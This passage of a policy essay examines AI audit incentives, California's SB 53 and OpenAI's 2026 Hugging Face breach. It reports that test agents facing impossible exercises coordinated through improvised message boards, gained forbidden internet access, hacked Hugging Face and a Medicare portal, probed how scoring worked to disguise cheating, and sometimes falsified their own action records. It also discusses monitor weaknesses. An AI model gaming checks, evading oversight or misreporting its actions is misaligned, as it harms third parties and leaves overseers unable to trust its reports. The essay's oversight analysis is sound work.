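The biggest difference is in measurement. The legal limit for airborne particles in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent people measuring with the same equipment would get roughly the same result. No comparable limit exists for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Results can depend on how testers phrase their questions, which tools they give the model and how long they try. If a re-check gives a different result, the auditor can often defend the original one, which lowers the chance of detection.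 If that chance falls to 1%, the expected loss in the example falls from $10 million to $1 million.

Governments could test auditors on problems with known solutions. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. Braithwaite's drug-company manager did much the same when he slipped weak samples into a batch. A government could commission an AI model with a hidden flaw and see whether an auditor finds and reports it. This would reveal a careless or dishonest auditor, but it would not show whether any real model was safe, and a skilled auditor might realise it was being tested.

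AI audits also go out of date faster than factory audits. A factory is usually much the same ten days after an audit, but by then an AI developer may have changed its model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. They also call for new ways to pay auditors and for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

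Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join than the researchers needed. Only a handful of evaluators have the skills to test frontier AI, and they do not all specialise in the same dangers. A random draw could easily give a cybersecurity test to a group that mainly studies deception. A public body could instead choose from a short list of qualified evaluators, which would still take the decision away from the developer. Each assignment could last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex work where an auditor needs time to learn about a client.

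Finally, Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the board had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Even so, better audits led only the dirtiest plants to clean up. An AI developer that faces no penalty for an unfavorable audit has less reason to respond than Gujarat's plants did, even if the auditor is honest.

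## California: the company writes the rule and the state enforces it

In California, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks the law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first US law on frontier AI safety. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group to propose a different approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

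The result resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency has to approve the company's rules first.

### What SB 53 requires

The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue.

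A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one of its models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

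The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies as a result, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. It can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework, though honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

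Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone is injured or killed. Harm on the catastrophic scale described above also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk. No injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face breach, so a similar breach might count only if the agents had also deceived their developer.

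SB 53 also protects staff whose job is to assess or manage these dangers. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the company may not punish them for it or use a contract to silence them. SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists or nonprofits. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also let these staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and must give them monthly updates.

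Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the reports on incidents and internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. California has therefore given public interest groups neither of the main powers that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for them: the right to see what the regulator sees and the right to bring a case.

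### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A company must describe how it decides whether a model is dangerous, but it can choose the threshold and the safeguards. A company that promises 1,000 hours of expert testing for biological dangers and does 900 has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and does 50 hours probably has not.

The penalty is also small. In the earlier release example, the company gained $0.8 billion by releasing its model too soon. California would have to prove 800 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel that gain, and the law does not explain how to count violations. The embarrassment of losing such a case might well hurt a company more than the fine.

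There are good reasons to let companies write their own safety rules. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay from the nonprofit Midas Project, cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to know the best standards. Braithwaite made much the same point about drug factories, but he also wanted the legislature to set minimum standards, which California did not do.

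### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, five weeks after the law took effect. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, explains that OpenAI was not certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

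OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table of what should follow from each rating. For High hacking ability, the safeguards include protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model that was good at hacking might sabotage the company's research or copy itself to an outside computer.

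The disagreement is over the phrase "in conjunction with" in the next column, which describes the danger. According to that column, a model able to get past OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction). The list of safeguards does not repeat the condition about autonomy.

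The Midas Project records changes to AI companies' safety policies, and apparent violations of them, on a public site called Watchtower. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In the system card, OpenAI had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

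The Midas Project's reading of the text is better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. The safeguard appears without any condition. A second table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model has High ability in any of the main categories. However, that instruction appears under long-range autonomy and is only a "potential response", so OpenAI could argue that the same condition applies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode is not neutral on the law's reach, since *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis, lists it as one of the bill's sponsors.

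OpenAI's interpretation also depends on the model's long-range autonomy, but the company conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on indirect ones. The US government's AI testing centre found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours, but the model solved none of the problems in a test by the security firm Irregular, which required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

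OpenAI could not rule out High hacking ability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It also could not reliably measure autonomy, but there it relied on the indirect tests and its experts' judgement and did not apply the extra safeguards. A consistently cautious company would have applied both sets of safeguards.

If the Midas Project has read the text correctly, OpenAI has little defence on the facts, because the company acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was only retrospective and would not have been adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue.

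OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem by rewriting the clause before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The public could not tell whether the office accepted OpenAI's interpretation, was still investigating or had never looked at the complaint. Secrecy during an investigation may be justified, but it also kept other developers from learning how California would interpret an unclear promise.

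### Does enforcement reward vague rules?

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It is now the company's official framework under SB 53 and also serves as a public summary of its safety policy for the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents describe hacking ability in almost the same words but attach different consequences to it.

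| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Those, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
| A model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | A list of safeguards, including some against misalignment | "Appropriate" safeguards |
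| A model can attack many well-defended systems without human help | Development stops until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |

The new document covers more dangers, but a complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would be much harder to prove under it, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are appropriate and how much risk is acceptable. The European requirements may explain the change better than the February dispute does.

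This difference mattered after the Hugging Face breach in July, when Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. Calvin asked whether OpenAI would have suitable safeguards before going further, as that framework requires. Even if they were right about the models, the document that OpenAI had chosen for SB 53 no longer required it to stop development.

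Anthropic had also separated its legal duties from its more detailed promises. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law in place of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework sorts risks into levels but does not commit Anthropic to specific safeguards for each. California can therefore penalise Anthropic for breaking the framework, but breaking the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy may have no legal consequence.

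Precise rules are easier to enforce. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but outsiders could see the problem without access to its internal records. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", they would have had little basis for saying it broke its promise.

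SB 53 gives companies a reason to write weak frameworks, and stricter enforcement would strengthen that reason. A company gains nothing under the law by promising more than it must, and the attorney general could use every specific promise against it. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic fits this, although neither company has said that it wanted to reduce its legal risk.

Courts could deal with part of the problem. They often interpret unclear contracts against the party that wrote them, and if they treated safety frameworks the same way, they would interpret OpenAI's ambiguous wording against OpenAI. But companies could respond by replacing ambiguous promises with clear but weak ones, and a court cannot read a strict limit into a document that leaves everything to the company's judgement.

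The ban on misleading statements provides some protection. It covers what a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, not just what it puts in its official framework. If OpenAI told the public it was following the Preparedness Framework while knowing it was not, California might still have a case. A knowingly false statement is probably harder to prove than a missed deadline or test, because the company could reply that it honestly read its own wording differently.

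A minimum standard would do more, because a company could not escape it by rewriting its framework. Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where an expert nonprofit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission writes the standards that American companies must follow. The people writing the standards would still know less about the models than the companies do, but companies would no longer choose how strict the rules were.

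### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

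The case does not seem to be based on SB 53. IBTimes UK and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) both describe claims under broader state law, and neither mentions SB 53. SB 53 leaves a company's other legal duties in place, so Bonta did not have to choose between enforcing it and enforcing other state laws.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained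 administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure does not mean that investigators have confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

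The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained unfairly and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users as a violation.

The court order may matter more than the money and could explain why Bonta used other laws. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines when a company breaks its framework, but it does not mention orders to change how the company tests its models. The older laws also let the state challenge dangerous conduct that a framework permits. But the state then has to persuade a judge that the conduct was unfair or a nuisance, which may be harder than showing that it broke a clear written rule.

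OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports on the breach and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, which supports OpenAI's complaint about being singled out but doesn't show that OpenAI handled the problem lawfully. As of November, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

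### Where the division of labour can fail

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI wrote the rule, the Midas Project compared it with what the company had done, and the attorney general had to decide whether to act. OpenAI had already weakened this check by writing an ambiguous rule. A company can also weaken it by moving stricter promises out of the document that the state enforces.

The Midas Project can work only with what companies make public, and it relied heavily on OpenAI's candour. Without the system card, outsiders would not have known that the internal monitoring fell short. A company whose admissions are used against it may publish less next time. SB 53 limits this by requiring some disclosure, but companies can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details if they explain why.

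A dispute with Google shows how little an outsider can do when a company does not explain itself. Google had promised new safety tests whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new tests, Google first said that its existing tests applied, and later that it had done more testing and the model was safe. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, but the nonprofit had no way to check. SB 53 may not help much, because each company states in its own framework when a changed model needs a new report.

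A nonprofit that exists to find broken promises may also read an unclear clause too harshly, and a company can lose business over a false accusation. A prompt official decision would protect both the public and the company. But the attorney general does not have to answer a complaint, and Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

The state has its own conflict of interest. The Los Angeles Times reports that California companies attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might hesitate to act against companies that bring in so much tax revenue.

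Congress could also override California, because SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress block state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the White House did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

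## Outside investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

Although SB 53 did not require it, OpenAI let outside researchers into its offices to study the Hugging Face breach well before California sued the company over it. The episode is a good test of how independent an investigation can be when the company being investigated invites the investigators, supplies the evidence and can remove parts of their report.

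### The breach and how it became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on 898 exercises known as ExploitGym. Each AI agent, a copy of a model that carries out long tasks by itself, was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But perhaps 30% to 40% of the exercises had no valid solution, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for each other on one of OpenAI's servers, found a way onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

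Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told both Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed further details in stages. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services. At a security conference in August, it said that agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. On 26 August, it disclosed that an internal team had noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board. OpenAI conceded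 that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

### What the investigators were allowed to do

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. METR had called publicly for independent investigations of such incidents, but OpenAI decided whether to allow this one, and the two sides agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes Greenblatt as contracting with METR, so one small team investigated, rather than two organizations working separately.

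The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists what METR thought a thorough investigation would need, so readers can compare that list with what the team got.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
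| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the agreed questions did not cover training |

OpenAI said it had locked the main model away after the breach, so even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test how the model would behave in a slightly different situation.

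The transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, were a bigger concern at first. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Investigators who see only a selection can't easily tell what is missing. The team pointed this out in its drafts, and OpenAI invited it back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

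To check whether this was enough, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from these that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI therefore could not have hidden many of the agents involved, at least on that board and between those dates. This is the strongest part of the investigation because it didn't rely on OpenAI's word. But the check would have been impossible if OpenAI had kept to its original plan of a two-day visit.

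METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit tenfold. Accepting credits creates a much smaller conflict of interest than taking a fee, because the nonprofits could not spend them on anything else. Still, three people could not have read that much material in six days without the AI tools OpenAI provided.

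The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but could not rule it out. They checked what they could by hand, but the model had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

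### What they could ask and publish

The investigation covered seven questions. Six were similar to questions METR had proposed, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide anything. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The design had contributed, because so many of the exercises were impossible.

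The agreement let the investigators examine the agents' actions in detail but left out almost everything about OpenAI's own conduct, so they could say very little about whether managers should have stopped the agents. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation, its plans to prevent another breach or the extent of the damage, nor did they examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It chose 26 June because it believed that agents first gained full control of the affected server that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last serious attack on Hugging Face.

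OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, which it had agreed in advance to let the team describe. For example, the team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

In return, Wijk and colleagues could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that were not noted in the text, and they said it had not. A reader who trusts METR can therefore be fairly confident in the report without seeing the missing passages.

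OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the team changed some of it. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

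The footnote is admirably frank, and it confirms that an evaluator that takes no fee can still feel pressure to protect its access. The team's worry was partly selfish, but the public also loses if companies stop letting investigators in. Investigators would have much less reason to soften their language if the company could not refuse an investigation.

### Where the two accounts differ

The outside report showed that the attack was larger than the public had thought. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed only one or two agents were involved. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's summary of its findings, published the same day, describes a "swarm" but gives no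 number.

They also disagreed about the agents' motive. On 21 July OpenAI had said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the answers but thought the scoring system would check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. This is more worrying than stealing answers, because an agent that studies how people check its work may learn to defeat the checks. By August, OpenAI had moved some way towards this view. It still named looking up solutions as a main cause, but acknowledged that many agents had continued the attack after finding the correct answers.

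The two accounts of how many agents refused to join in differed mostly in emphasis. OpenAI quoted several that recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and found that over 90% quickly took part. Both can be true, but someone who read only OpenAI's summary would probably think refusal was more common than it was.

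Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the agents in their transcripts had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases were small experiments, and the researchers saw no sign that agents were trying to fool people rather than the automatic scoring system. Even so, companies and outside investigators rely on these records to learn what agents have done. OpenAI's summary does not mention the falsified records.

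The company's account was more revealing in other respects. On 26 August, OpenAI disclosed the warnings missed in May and admitted that it had not run its usual monitoring on the tests involved. No outsider forced it to publish these facts, which are more embarrassing for its managers than anything in the nonprofits' report. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have left them out.

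But outsiders had little way to check this part of the account. OpenAI claimed, for instance, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, external advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings, but OpenAI had engaged those advisers itself. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to assess its claims, although OpenAI had reviewed theirs.

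### The private review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood had meanwhile been examining OpenAI's internal monitoring, the system that checks its AI agents for signs of misbehaviour. This separate pilot review ran from 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, to 11 August. CNA reports that each nonprofit sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers had to use company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

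The two researchers found several weaknesses and described them to OpenAI in a private 61-page report. The public learned of the review on 22 October, more than ten weeks after it ended, and only in broad terms. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not verified this.

OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the public summary, and this time the nonprofits could not independently disclose what it had removed. The terms of their work with AI companies had varied all year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI and three other developers, stated that nothing important was missing except where the text noted it. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) post about its testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. By August, METR could vouch that the Hugging Face report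 was complete, but the October summary had no such independent assurance. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

There are good reasons to keep much of such a review private. A detailed account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help a hacker, or an AI agent that found it online. Companies also worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying a CNBC report, says that the nonprofits never intended this pilot to make the system fully transparent to the public.

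These reasons justify hiding the details, but not whether OpenAI removed something important, since disclosing that wouldn't help hackers. Secrecy also doesn't explain why nobody verified the fixes. The reviewers could have returned, tested them and published only whether they worked.

The delay mattered too. When OpenAI argued on 26 August that better monitoring could have caught the attack, the review had been over for two weeks, but readers at the time had no way of knowing that outsiders had recently found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI may already have fixed those weaknesses by then, and it was expanding the system while the reviewers were there.

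### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response.

Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor how AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety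 groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for looking at an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access. All three former employees thought the stated reasons were pretexts.

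OpenAI denied this. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found clear breaches of its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken the rules more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

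The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both the former employees and OpenAI have an obvious interest in a flattering explanation. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi is very critical of OpenAI but acknowledges that a company may have legal or ethical reasons not to publish what it knows about former staff. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI withheld the details even from him, which would be harder to justify on grounds of privacy.

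SB 53 might not help much. It may cover the warnings Korbak says he gave inside the company, but not conversations with a nonprofit, even one the employer has invited in.

### Why evaluators need staff who can talk

Investigators can learn from records only what they know to ask for. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's researchers told the team things it could not have learned from the messages alone. They explained how the company had put the transcripts together, which the team needed to know before it could judge what was missing. Several also said that OpenAI's models had been improvising message boards since at least May, before the period that the investigation covered. Another researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why they followed each other's instructions so readily.

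In November, OpenAI's contracts with evaluators restricted which employees the evaluators could freely approach. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR at the time that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Even a small risk of dismissal can stop an employee from volunteering information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would lose shares worth $5 million if OpenAI dismissed her, and she thinks there is a 2% chance that a frank conversation with an evaluator would lead to her dismissal. Her expected loss from the conversation is $100,000, and she gains nothing from it personally. She may still answer direct questions, because refusing would look strange, but she has a strong reason not to mention a problem that nobody has asked about.

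This is why the dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. In their letter, the three former employees asked the company to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would let the employee in the example know in advance which conversations are safe. The former employees also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. Agreeing is easy, however, and the company would do more to reassure its staff by publishing the rules and letting someone independent review future dismissals of people who work with evaluators.

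### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face had noticed the intruders in its own systems, so OpenAI could not have kept that attack secret for long. A second incident shows how much more control over disclosure OpenAI may have when it is the first to know.

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to an online portal for Medicare, a public health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and at least ten days after the discovery. In the Hugging Face case, it had told the victim within a day of making the connection.

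The delay may have been innocent. OpenAI was reviewing months of activity by its agents and notifying the affected organisations, and it may have needed time to confirm what had happened. But until OpenAI gave the warning, a government that had not spotted the access itself had no reason to look for damage or warn patients whose information might be at risk. It was less clear that an early warning served OpenAI's own interest, because each new incident made the Hugging Face breach look less like an isolated failure.

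Neither of the outside reviews would have uncovered the Medicare incident. The Hugging Face investigators had agreed not to examine whether agents had used the same message board to attack other targets, and the pilot review covered the monitoring system. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face breach. It had not yet discovered the Medicare access, so the statement may have been honest, but such an assurance is weak evidence while a company is still searching its own records.

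A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would leave less to the company's judgement. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have passed before 10 September unless OpenAI discovered the incident on or after 26 August. But the law defines incidents narrowly and may well exclude this one. Even if the law applied, the report would have gone to California's emergency office, which might not have passed it on to the people running the portal.

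## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI to answer seven questions. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators much more access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

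Outsiders had tested these companies' models for years. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and before GPT-5's release those groups examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers or help with hacking. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not whether staff ignored a warning, switched off a safeguard or were already using a stronger model themselves. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff, can look into those questions too.

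In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took a step in this direction by letting METR examine their most capable internal models for a month, including the models' raw written reasoning. The September pledges went further because an employee does not need a new agreement for each question.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had brought in a team of six from METR. According to CNA, the team has company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact some material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

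Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR had agreed to write the review before the new arrangement existed, under much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they relied only on the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything in the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

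The veto mattered even though Anthropic did not use it. A reviewer who knows the company can suppress her report has a reason to write one it won't want to suppress. If Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have learned the review existed. Removing the veto is probably the most valuable part of the October terms.

The value of the new terms will depend partly on who decides which architectural details are too sensitive to publish, and how broadly they define that category. It will also depend on what Anthropic's risk teams can see, since METR's access is set to match theirs. An outsider with the same access as the risk team can find what the team overlooked, but may not find something that management has kept from both of them.

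### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the work as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord.

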